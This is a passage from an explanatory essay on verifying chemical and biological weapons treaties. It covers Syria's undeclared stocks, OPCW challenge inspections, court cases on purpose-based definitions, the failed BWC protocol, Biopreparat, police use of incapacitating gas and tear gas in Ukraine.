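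President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons anyway (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). In one case, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a pressurised cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

Inspectors had noticed early on that Syria's declaration contained discrepancies. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 issues that its staff have raised since 2014. Only seven were resolved by May 2026, and the other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. The checks revealed these discrepancies, but inspectors needed the government's help to explain them. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) describes "11 years of obstruction by the former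 regime".

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, its governing body of 41 states, gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had. The demand covered sarin and its precursors, as well as any chlorine "not intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. Syria also uses chlorine to treat drinking water, so under the general purpose criterion the government had to report which of its chlorine it intended for weapons. Syria did nothing within the 90 days, and in April 2021 the treaty's members suspended several of its rights.

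After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities let inspectors in and gave them documents, and former weapons experts agreed to interviews. The OPCW now has information on more than 100 possible weapons sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). At the Security Council, Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly, while Britain's delegate called the find further proof that Assad had set out to deceive.

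The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. The remaining work may be slow, partly because the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

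Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, former experts told the OPCW of 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to leave them in place. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

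Syria was a fairly easy case for the purpose test because a rocket filled with sarin is clearly a weapon. The difficulty was finding the weapons, and for more than a decade inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration was wrong but couldn't locate the missing ones.

### Challenge inspections

The negotiators created the challenge inspection in case a state hid a programme at a site it never declared. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

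The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It then has up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to let inspectors inside the site, although they can watch the exits before that. Once they are inside, the state may cover sensitive equipment, shut down computers and limit which rooms they see, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding is unrelated to chemical weapons. These rules protect military and commercial secrets, but a delay of four and a half days may also give a state enough time to clean a small laboratory.

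No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the treaty entered into force, likely for several reasons. An accuser might have to reveal how it knows about the site, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could face a challenge in return. Participants in the 2002 workshop heard that the OPCW's practice runs had revealed significant logistical problems. In Syria, members also had less need of the procedure because a special decision in 2013 already let them name suspicious sites for inspectors to visit.

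The OPCW's staff can't make up for this reluctance because they cannot start any investigation themselves, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). After reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, the states concerned held discussions under the treaty's consultation procedure. By March 2026 the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more.

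The threat of a challenge may still have discouraged some cheating, which is hard to measure. It evidently didn't discourage Assad.

### Toxic chemicals outside the schedules

Verification is much narrower than the prohibition. In 1998 a British, American and Canadian task force listed 21 industrial chemicals that would be especially hazardous if released, and Pearson reprints the list. The general purpose criterion covers all 21, but only three of them (phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and phosphorus trichloride) are on the schedules. Ethylene oxide and formaldehyde are organic chemicals, so large plants that make them belong to the fourth class. The other 16, including chlorine and ammonia, don't fall into any of the four classes.

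The same problem arises with smaller quantities of new or obscure poisons. In February 2026 five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin originally from a South American frog. Chemists have made it since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers, but gave up on it as a drug because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. It is more toxic than VX but is not on the schedules. The OPCW's director-general confirmed that using it to kill a person would make it a chemical weapon, but a laboratory that made a few grams would never have had to declare them.

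Pearson, a professor at the University of Bradford, argued in 2006 that national authorities have to fill this gap. Article VI requires each state to ensure that people in its territory make, keep and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. Pearson also thought the gap had become more dangerous. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had wanted chemical weapons to use at a time it chose, and terrorists would want the same. Neither needed a stockpile of specially made agents that would keep for years, so a common industrial chemical could be good enough.

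Pearson proposed borrowing data from chemical safety regulators. Governments were already collecting figures on the toxicity and tonnage of industrial chemicals to protect workers and the environment. A national authority could use these figures to identify the most dangerous substances available in quantity, then require secure storage and control access to them. Pearson also wanted each authority to tell the OPCW what it was doing to apply the criterion.

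Safety data were incomplete at the time. An American study had found no basic toxicity data publicly available for 43% of the chemicals that the country made or imported in the largest amounts. The European Union had selected 141 high-volume chemicals for risk assessment since 1993 and had finished assessing 27. Pearson also recognised that a new poison might not appear in these records if its maker never put it on the market. More fundamentally, a safety register records how poisonous a chemical is and how much of it exists, so an authority can use it to decide where to look but still has to find out what the owner wants the chemical for.

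The OPCW's scientific advisers took a more relaxed view in 2003. They accepted that the number of unlisted chemicals that could do serious harm had grown significantly, but argued that some chemicals will be unlisted wherever the line is drawn, and that some risk is unavoidable if verification is to stay "acceptable, feasible, and affordable". That seems right for international inspection, and it makes the national authorities' work more important.

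National authorities have only partly filled the gap. The European Union's registration system, which Pearson had hoped would help, took effect in 2007 and covers chemicals that a company makes or imports at a tonne or more a year. European authorities therefore have much of the information he wanted, but it is less clear how many use it to look for weapons.

Britain reported more than most states, and its annual report for 2003 had a section on the criterion. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* lists declarations, inspections and licensing as its key subjects, which mostly concern scheduled chemicals and declared plants. States don't seem to have a common system for reporting how they police other chemicals and plants.

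### Proving purpose in court

National law does apply to unlisted chemicals, but it is usually enforced after something has gone wrong. Police can search a house, read messages and question a suspect's friends, so they can get much better evidence of intention than an inspector who spends a day at a factory. Under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, the test is whether a person intended only permitted uses, and courts must consider types and quantities in deciding this. Quantity is therefore evidence of purpose under the Act, rather than a separate condition as it is in the treaty.

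The American statute of 1998 follows the treaty more closely and makes it a crime to possess or use a toxic chemical that fails either of the treaty's two conditions. The maximum sentence is life in prison, or death if the crime kills someone. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered how far this definition reaches.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered her friend's child. Bond stole an arsenic-based chemical from her employer and bought another chemical online. Over several months, she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend noticed them most of the time and suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced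 her to six years in prison.

All nine justices ruled for Bond, although the prosecutors had a strong case on the wording. The chemicals were toxic, and injuring a rival is not a peaceful purpose. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to make a local assault a federal chemical weapons crime. He relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", and pointed out that the government's reading would cover a parent who poisoned the children's goldfish with vinegar. The other three justices thought that the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct, but that Congress had no power to criminalize it.

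The decision rests on the division of power between the federal government and the states, so it doesn't settle what the treaty means in other countries. But the majority saw how much a purpose-based definition could cover and declined to apply it that broadly. American prosecutors now have to show more than a toxic chemical and a bad purpose if the crime is purely local. Courts could also resist an equally broad purpose clause in an AI ban if a prosecutor used it against, say, a student who had made a small model slightly better at chess.

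American law on biological weapons makes purpose easier to prove. Under the original offence, now 18 U.S.C. 175(a), prosecutors have to show that the accused had a germ or toxin for use as a weapon. In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence, section 175(b), punishable by up to ten years in prison. It applies to anyone who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or in a quantity that is "not reasonably justified" by a protective, research or other peaceful purpose. Prosecutors don't have to prove a plan to hurt anyone, and they can ask a microbiologist whether the defendant's explanation fits the type and amount of agent found. The research also has to be "bona fide", so a defendant who kept ricin as a hobby can't simply call it research.

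The easier test can also lead to investigations of people who are odd but harmless. In 2004 police in Buffalo, New York, came to the home of Steve Kurtz, an art professor whose wife had just died of heart failure, and noticed laboratory equipment that he used to grow harmless bacteria for exhibitions about biotechnology. Federal agents investigated him under the biological weapons law, but a grand jury charged him only with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria. A judge dismissed the case in 2008.

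## Why purpose could not be verified in biology

The American possession offence works because police can search a laboratory and a microbiologist can tell a court whether the owner's explanation fits what the police found. The biological convention has no inspectors to do the same between states. As a last resort, a state can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

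The negotiators of 1971 deliberately left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and British and American officials doubted that visits to germ laboratories would do much to establish compliance. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons, so it had little to lose from a treaty that nobody could verify.

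In 1986 members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange annual reports, which now cover vaccine plants, high-security laboratories and defensive programmes. By early December 2025, a record 117 of the 189 members had submitted reports for that year. But Guthrie (2025), who writes daily summaries of the convention's meetings, notes broad agreement that the reports contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying.

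### Stocks that grow

A material balance works for phosgene because a tonne of it stays a tonne until somebody uses it or lets it escape. Living organisms reproduce and die, which Guthrie gives as one reason why the method is hard to apply in biology. Suppose a well-fed bacterium doubles every hour. Thirty doublings multiply its mass about a billion times, which is the ratio between a milligram and a tonne:

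> 1 mg × 2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 × 10⁹ mg ≈ 1 tonne

A real culture grows more slowly, because it runs out of food and has to be moved into larger vessels. Still, a small stock is a very poor guide to how much its owner could have a few weeks later, and in this respect a culture is more like a computer file than a chemical.

This badly weakens the types-and-quantities test. Forty tonnes of phosgene with no customer would reveal a chemical weapons programme, but a government preparing for germ warfare doesn't need a large stockpile. It can keep a few vials in a freezer, as a vaccine laboratory does, and grow more when it wants a weapon. The type of agent isn't much more informative. Anthrax bacteria live in the soil of many countries and kill cattle, so many veterinary laboratories have good reasons to keep them.

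Toxins are easier to verify than organisms because they don't reproduce, even when a living thing made them. Two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, are covered by the biological convention and also listed in Schedule 1 of the chemical convention, so OPCW inspectors can check declared amounts.

### Shared equipment, clean tanks and trade secrets

A factory that grows bacteria for weapons needs fermenters (heated tanks in which microbes multiply), centrifuges and dryers. Vaccine makers buy the same machines. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that early control efforts even considered restricting breweries. Iraq told United Nations inspectors in the early 1990s that its Al Hakam plant made animal feed, but it had built the plant to make anthrax and botulinum toxin.

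Even a chamber for exposing animals to airborne germs has a defensive use, since researchers have to test vaccines against inhaled diseases. Machinery for filling bombs would be much harder to explain as defensive, but a government can keep it at a military base or put off building it until it has decided to fight.

Evidence in biology can also disappear quickly. Vaccine plants sterilise their fermenters with steam between batches, so a spotless tank isn't suspicious, and an illegal weapons laboratory can destroy its cultures in the same machine that sterilises its waste. Attempts to destroy evidence don't always work. In 1988 the Soviet authorities soaked a large stock of anthrax in bleach and buried it on an island in the Aral Sea, and American specialists found live spores in the soil in the 1990s. But most germs are less hardy than anthrax, and inspectors would have to know where to look.

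Biotechnology companies have a stronger reason than chemical firms for not letting visitors take samples. The most valuable thing in a biotechnology plant may be a strain of microbe the company has spent years improving, and anyone who leaves with a few living cells can grow more. Defence laboratories fear that a visitor who learns which germs they study, and which vaccines have failed, will also learn where an army is vulnerable. A weapons laboratory would give the same reasons for keeping visitors out, so a refusal would not reveal a laboratory's purpose.

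### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped write the convention, signed it in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. By 1974 it had created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat did make these, which is partly why it was good cover. It also ran institutes and factories that developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons, alongside the army's own laboratories. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

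In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, which can spread anthrax, and several respected Western scientists found this plausible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson could not interview families and map where the victims had been until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site on a single day.

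Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, knowing what to look for, and found large fermenters and chambers for testing airborne germs. Their hosts said all of it was for defence. According to the British account, a laboratory worker at a Siberian institute mentioned research on smallpox virus, which was supposed to exist in only two laboratories in the world, and more senior staff then denied doing such research.

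The visitors left convinced, but they had no proof. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. Russian teams visited American drug company plants, which added to the industry's dislike of inspections. The arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s over access to military laboratories, and Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

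Routine inspections might have exposed Biopreparat sooner. They would at least have forced its managers to explain the size of their equipment repeatedly to inspectors who could compare the answers. But the strongest evidence came from a defector, an indiscreet employee and eventually a president, and it is hard to design an inspection system that relies on such disclosures.

### Twenty-one ways to check

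In 1991 the convention's members asked government experts whether verification was technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, some for use at a site and others from a distance. It considered what each could contribute and where it would fail. The measures fall into seven kinds:

| Kind of measure | Examples | What inspectors might learn | Main weakness |
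|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring information | Scientific papers, laws, trade records | A group of scientists has stopped publishing, or a country imports more equipment than it seems to need | Secret programmes leave few public records |
| Declarations | Reports on laboratories and production | A baseline for comparison | A cheat can leave a site out |
| Remote sensing | Satellites, aircraft | New buildings, guards, unusual ventilation | Nobody can see what is growing inside |
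| Inspection from outside | Air, soil or water samples near a plant | Traces of an escaped agent | Many agents occur naturally, and good filters stop leaks |
| Exchange visits | Scientists working in each other's laboratories | How a laboratory normally operates | The host chooses what to show |
| Inspection on site | Interviews, audits, equipment checks, samples, medical examinations | Contradictions between staff, records and machines | Visits threaten secrets, and most findings have an innocent explanation |
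| Continuous monitoring | Instruments or resident inspectors | A change of product between visits | High cost and constant intrusion |

VEREX concluded in September 1993 that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but that combinations could help to separate permitted from prohibited work. For example, inspectors can compare a declaration with a satellite picture, then ask about the differences during a visit. The group's report, as quoted by Guthrie, found that "some of the potential verification measures" would strengthen the convention. States have quoted this cautious sentence in support of quite different policies.

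The report is also old, and Guthrie points out that nobody has thoroughly examined the science of verification since. In 1993, reading an organism's full genetic sequence was a major research project, whereas a laboratory can now do it in a day or so. That makes it much easier to establish what a microbe is and whether someone has altered it, but no easier to establish why they altered it.

### The protocol of 2001

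Negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their defensive programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random, asked for clarification when a declaration looked wrong, and investigated suspected violations.

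On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft protocol and that no amendments would change that. His main argument was that it wouldn't catch violators. Far more places could make a biological weapon than states would have to declare, and inspectors couldn't establish a site's purpose in a short visit. A state that cheated might pass a visit and cite the result as proof of compliance.

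Supporters of the protocol replied that nobody had promised it would catch every violation. A government with a secret programme would have to lie in its declaration or build a separate hidden site, and either would cost money and increase the number of people who could reveal the programme. If a declared vaccine plant had no vaccine customers, the organisation could at least demand an explanation. Supporters also thought it unfair to compare the protocol with perfect verification when the alternative was no verification.

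Mahley's second objection was that the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". American drug companies feared that inspections would expose their strains and methods. The Pentagon had the same fear about its defensive research, which included secret projects that journalists revealed that September. Supporters replied that the draft's rules on managed access let the host cover equipment and restrict samples. Several countries had tried such rules in practice visits during the 1990s, and chemical companies already operated under OPCW inspections.

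This reply was fair, but supporters couldn't fully answer either of the two American objections without conceding something on the other, because the more a host may conceal, the less an inspector can learn about purpose.

The United States also thought that the protocol would weaken controls on exports of biological equipment. Iran and others had long wanted those controls relaxed for treaty members, arguing that the convention promises peaceful exchange. European governments answered that the draft let each exporter refuse a sale, and some importing countries disliked the draft for that reason.

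The negotiating group worked by consensus, so it stopped. Guthrie notes that several delegations wanted to continue and could have done so without the consensus rule. A smaller treaty without the United States might have provided some experience of inspecting biological sites. Almost no such experience exists outside Russia and Iraq.

### Russia's complaints about Ukraine

In 2022, as it invaded Ukraine, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The disagreement was over the laboratories' purpose. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon had supported them since 2005 under a programme to secure dangerous germs left over from Soviet times, or that they kept such germs and studied diseases carried by animals.

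As evidence of a weapons programme, Russia cited the collections of germs, research on migrating birds, shipments of samples abroad and Ukrainian orders in February 2022 to destroy cultures. The United States and Ukraine said the work was ordinary disease surveillance. The World Health Organization had advised Ukraine to destroy its most dangerous germs in case shelling released them, but a laboratory hiding a weapons programme would also have destroyed its cultures at that time.

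The evidence strongly favours the innocent explanation. Russia showed no weapon, factory or plan of attack, and outside biologists who read its documents, including some Russians, saw routine public health work. But the convention gave Ukraine no recognised way to prove its innocence. Members held a formal consultative meeting in September 2022, only the second in the treaty's history, and couldn't agree on whether the answers had resolved Russia's questions. The first such meeting, in 1997, considered Cuba's claim that an American aircraft had dropped crop-eating insects, and was also inconclusive.

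Russia then became the first state to use the convention's procedure for complaints to the Security Council, and asked for a commission of investigation. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for one. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The United Nations disarmament office said it knew of no weapons programme in Ukraine, but had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Russia has kept repeating the charge.

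An inspectorate might not have persuaded Russia, since a government that wants a pretext can reject any finding. But it could have given the ten abstaining countries a report by people who had been inside the laboratories. One useful effect of the charges, according to a feature from the Arms Control Association (2024), was to help bring members back to discussing verification.

### Back to Geneva

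The review conference of December 2022 set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. The United States had proposed such a group the year before, according to CBW Events, which publishes Guthrie's reports. Members gave it 60 days of substantive talks over four years. They have spent much of that time on procedure, foreign aid and export controls, and little on how an inspector would tell a vaccine from a weapon. Guthrie says diplomats rarely mention the general purpose criterion directly, although analysts think it essential to understanding compliance.

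CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports a clear consensus in February 2026 that the next review conference should create a body, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification. This was the group's only agreement on verification. Under the plan discussed in 2025, the body would meet for 20 days a year at a cost of about $600,000, roughly 30% of the convention's annual budget, and inspections would cost far more.

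Delegations still disagreed about what the new body should consider. The United States wanted to limit verification to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to check whether rich countries were keeping the promise of peaceful exchange. At the August session, a Dutch diplomat proposed a compromise using terms from Article I. The items for discussion in the United Nations transcript include prohibited activities, equipment, and agents and toxins "including quantities". The types-and-quantities test was therefore still a topic for discussion more than fifty years after the treaty opened for signature.

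By the end of August, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States had questioned the phrase "legally-binding", while others insisted that voluntary verification did not count as verification. Russia and Iran had objected most often in recent sessions. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Washington security nonprofit NTI, describes another deep disagreement, over controls on transfers of biological materials. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could collapse if the group didn't finish in December.

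The tenth and last planned session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to complete the report. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, reminded delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported. The annual meeting the following week is due to choose dates for the 2027 review conference. Even if that conference approves everything, the new body would start by studying verification, and a treaty with inspectors would be many years away.

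### The American proposal to verify with AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". This surprised people who remembered the United States rejecting a draft verification protocol in 2001. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel accepts the technical objections but thinks specialists are missing an unexpected political opening.

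Little has come of the AI system so far. The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed* reports an expectation of at least a concept note or a working paper before the December 2025 meetings. The United States instead held a lunchtime event on 15 December with Thomas DiNanno, its under secretary of state for arms control. The system doesn't seem to have featured in the negotiations of February or August 2026.

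Software could help check compliance by comparing declarations, scientific papers and trade records from 189 countries, more than a small staff could read, and flagging inconsistencies. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can't create a verification regime that members haven't agreed to, but could help them collect and interpret information. Guthrie warns that a shared system might leak the secrets governments gave it, and that governments might not trust an accusation if nobody could see how the system had reached it. The system would also depend on the information states chose to give it.

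### Can weak evidence add up?

Those who call biological verification impossible point out that the same equipment and germs serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. Lewis also objects on political grounds that remote verification is difficult without the inspected state's consent. If so, inspections would mostly burden honest countries and might help dishonest ones appear compliant.

The opposing view, which goes back to VEREX, is that inspectors don't need one decisive sign. Suppose that one in a hundred sites of some kind hides weapons work. Inspectors look for five signs, such as oversized fermenters, missing customers or scientists who have stopped publishing, and each is twice as likely at a guilty site as at an honest one. If the signs are independent, finding all five multiplies the odds by 2⁵, or 32:

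> 1:99 × 32 = 32:99, or a probability of about 24%

That would justify a closer look, though not an accusation. But the signs probably aren't independent. A vaccine plant that works for an army might have large tanks, few outside customers and secretive scientists, all for the same innocent reason. If the five signs together provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the odds rise fourfold and the probability is about 4%. A clever cheat would also learn which signs inspectors look for and avoid showing them.

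Iraq offers the best evidence for optimists about verification. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors asked foreign suppliers what they had sold the country. They learned that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to feed microbes, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Although the inspectors couldn't measure how many microbes Iraq had grown, they could compare the medium it had imported with the amount it could account for. Iraq had no good explanation for the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted making biological agents. It admitted putting them into bombs and missiles only after a senior official defected in August.

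These inspectors had far greater powers than any treaty is likely to provide, because Iraq had lost a war. A gap in Iraq's records had revealed a real programme, but similar evidence later misled people. In 2002 and 2003, the American and British governments cited growth medium that Iraq couldn't account for as one reason to believe it still had a germ weapons programme. After the invasion, search teams found no such weapons. Iraq's records were poor and its officials had lied before, so the unexplained growth medium had looked like evidence of a programme.

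The two sides also disagree about how much confidence a treaty needs. Guthrie notes that doubling the money spent on verification doesn't double confidence in compliance, and that deciding how much is enough is a matter of policy. The sceptics are right if the standard is proof of purpose. But weak evidence seems worth collecting if inspections only have to make a large secret programme more expensive and more likely to be discovered, provided that governments treat such evidence as a reason to investigate further. It would be much less useful against a small team with a few vials.

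## What the permitted purposes have let through

The treaties permit some dangerous work, so inspectors would have to leave it alone even if they knew every owner's intentions. The chemical convention lets police use toxic chemicals, and both conventions let governments prepare defences against the weapons they ban. Both also protect peaceful research, even if an experiment could go badly wrong.

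### Gas for the police

On 23 October 2002, more than forty Chechen separatists seized a Moscow theatre and held over nine hundred people, demanding that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Eighteen suicide bombers sat among the hostages. Before dawn on 26 October, Russian security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system and stormed the building. Most of the bombers were unconscious when the assault team shot them, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011).

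The gas may well have prevented an explosion, but it also killed many hostages. More than 730 hostages survived. By the end of 2002 investigators had counted 129 deaths, or about one hostage in seven, and bullets had caused only four of them. The Russian government blamed the deaths on the gas combined with stress, dehydration and existing illness, and described the gas only as a compound "of a general narcotic action". Survivors and relatives complained that hospital doctors had not known what they were treating. British government chemists later found traces of carfentanil and remifentanil, two relatives of the painkiller fentanyl, in samples from British survivors.

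The court ruled under human rights law that the authorities were entitled to use the gas but had violated the hostages' right to life by planning the rescue badly (Odynova, *Strasbourg Awards Dubrovka Hostages $1.6M*, 2011). Under the chemical convention, freeing hostages is plainly law enforcement, so the operation met the intent condition. The open question was whether the gas was a type suited to law enforcement, and the treaty doesn't list which chemicals are.

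Chayes, Meselson and Smith had proposed an answer in June 1994, in guidelines reprinted in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). Police could use a chemical on people for its toxic effects only if it met the treaty's definition of a riot control agent. Such an agent is not listed in the treaty's schedules, works rapidly, and has effects that "disappear within a short time" after exposure. (The guidelines made a separate exception for court-ordered executions.) The Moscow gas would have failed this test because it killed many of the people who breathed it.

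Chayes and colleagues worried about a loophole in the declaration rules. A state has to tell the OPCW which chemicals it holds for riot control, but not which ones it holds for other kinds of law enforcement. Several states were then developing new disabling chemicals. Any of them could call its product police equipment and keep even the name of the chemical secret, so other governments could not have judged whether the purpose was genuine.

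### Tear gas and the edge of war

The treaty is vague about riot control agents partly because its negotiators wanted it to be. Malcolm Dando describes the negotiations in UNIDIR's *Disarmament Forum* (2002), drawing on an account by Ernest Harper, a major in the US Marines. The United States had long held that tear gas was not a chemical weapon, and a 1975 presidential order allowed its forces some uses of it in war. Many other countries, including American allies, feared that using any gas on a battlefield could lead to the use of lethal gas. The two sides agreed on a promise not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare". According to Harper, everyone then kept quiet about what that phrase meant so as not to upset the deal.

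That sentence supports two readings. The U.S. government analysis describes riot control agents as "defined separately from chemical weapons", which suggests that the treaty restricts only their use in war. Chayes and colleagues instead apply the general purpose criterion to them, as to any toxic chemical. They compare the two readings using the example of a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with tear gas. If the treaty restricts only use, a state may build any number of these shells as long as it doesn't fire them in war. Under the criterion, the state needs a permitted purpose for the shells. An army might need a few for training, but farms and hospitals have no use for them and police don't use artillery for crowd control, so a stockpile of them is a chemical weapon.

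This seems the better reading, since the treaty would hardly list riot control among the permitted purposes if riot control agents needed no permission.

The presidential order named four situations in which American forces might use tear gas, and Chayes and colleagues worked out which of them the treaty allows:

| Use in the 1975 order | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling rioting prisoners of war | Yes | Prisoners are no longer combatants, and the military objective is slight |
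| Driving off civilians whom an enemy is using as cover | No | It takes cover away from enemy troops, which is a military objective |
| Rescuing downed aircrew | Sometimes | Only if nobody uses the gas on enemy combatants |
| Protecting convoys behind the lines | Sometimes | Not if the attackers are fighting as part of a war |

Their guidelines forbid using a toxic chemical on enemy combatants for its toxic effects, whatever the purpose. They concede that a commander might, very rarely, gas enemy soldiers with no military aim, but they would make no exception for those cases because it would encourage states to make "self-serving claims about their intentions". So even strong defenders of the criterion stopped relying on purpose where a state would have the most reason to lie about it. When the United States ratified the treaty, President Clinton nevertheless accepted that all four uses remained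 available to American forces.

### The decision of 2021

Members did not deal with the kind of gas used in the Moscow siege until nineteen years later. On 1 December 2021, the treaty's annual conference declared that police use of aerosolised drugs that act mainly on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl, is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The decision had 52 state sponsors and passed by 85 votes to 10, according to the US State Department's *Condition 10(C) Report*. The report describes it as partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. LatestLY reported that the department also said the vote effectively ended an exemption that some countries had used to hide such work.

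The conference's reasoning concerned the type of chemical more than anyone's motives, so fentanyl would be the wrong type even for a police force that sincerely wanted to save every hostage. Fentanyl is safe enough when an anaesthetist measures the dose and watches the patient. When gas is released into a theatre full of hostages, people near a vent breathe in more than people at the back, and a child or someone with weak lungs may die from an amount that only makes a healthy adult drowsy. The gas also has to work before anyone can set off a bomb, so whoever releases it has a reason to use a lot. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) records all these points, which come from the organisation's scientific advisers.

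Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that there are about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming and medicine, and that the decision failed to specify which of them it banned, according to TASS. But the decision covers only their aerosol use in law enforcement, so it doesn't affect farming or medicine. A list would also have repeated the old mistake of leaving out whatever chemists invented next. Shulgin was right that the boundary is a little uncertain, since the decision identifies the drugs by where they mainly act in the body and many drugs act in several places.

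The decision is narrower than the State Department's statement implied. It does not address the use of these chemicals for other permitted purposes (OPCW, 2021), so a government can still study them as medicines or to protect its troops.

### Grenades in Ukrainian trenches

On 20 September 2024, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone approach and something drop into their trench. A soldier found a silver canister and smelled something pungent. He began to salivate, his eyes watered, and he left. Two days later, investigators collected the canister, soil from a dark stain beside it, and a comparison sample from about ten metres away.

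At Ukraine's request, the OPCW sent a team that interviewed witnesses, checked the time and location data in the photographs and took the samples to two laboratories. Both found CS, a common tear gas, in the canister and the stained soil. The OPCW (2024) published the result that November. In February 2025 it announced what its director-general called "the second confirmed instance" of riot control grenades on the front line in that region (OPCW, 2025). That report covered three alleged incidents, and laboratories found CS in samples from all three, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

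Police could lawfully have carried the same grenade for riot control. The laboratories could identify the CS but not its intended use, though the trench left little doubt that it wasn't meant for a riot. Reuters has reported that Western intelligence services believe Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainians into the open and then shoot them, which is a method of warfare on any reading of the treaty.

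In its two reports, the OPCW did not identify who had dropped the grenades, because Ukraine had asked only for technical help. In November 2026 Ukraine circulated its own 79-page report, which blames Russian troops for the Illinka attack. Ukraine also says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions filled with riot control agents or other toxic chemicals. Russia's envoy replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. On 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators (Dunya News, 2026, *Dozens of countries call on Russia*).

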